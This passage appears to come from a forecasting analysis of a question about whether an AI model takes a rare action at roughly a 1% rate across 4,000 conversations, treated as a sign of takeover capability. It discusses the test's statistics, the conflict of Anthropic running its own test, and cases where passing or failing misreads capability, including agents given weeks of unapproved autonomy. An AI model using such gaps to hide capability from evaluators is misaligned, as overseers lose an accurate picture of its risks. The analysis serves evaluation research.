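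The range allows for chance without making the task easy. Over 4,000 conversations, it is 20 to 80 actions. A model that acted exactly 1% of the time would fall outside this range less than once in 1,000 tests, and a model that acted only 0.2% of the time would fall inside it less than once in 1,000 tests.

The question's main weakness is that Anthropic both runs the test and decides whether to publish the results. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. If Anthropic dropped the test just as its models began to pass, the question would become void when the answer mattered most. An outside evaluator using the same settings would be a better source.

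The answer could be "yes" without any rise in takeover capability. Suppose a developer trains a model to give more varied answers so that customers can simulate opinion surveys. As a side effect, the model learns to choose rare options at the right rate and takes the action 38 times in 4,000 conversations. It is no better at anticipating opponents or revising a plan, and it has no more access than before. A model could also pass because its training data included a published solution. A forecaster who finds such explanations plausible should use something like the last row of the earlier table, where a success raises the estimate to 36% instead of 74%.

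The answer could also be "no" while takeover capability rises sharply. Suppose a company gives a team of agents shared memory, a large budget and permission to work for weeks without approval. The agents become much better at long contests and begin to beat experienced people who change tactics partway through. A fresh instance of the same model, with no memory and no one to consult, still never takes the rare action in 4,000 conversations.
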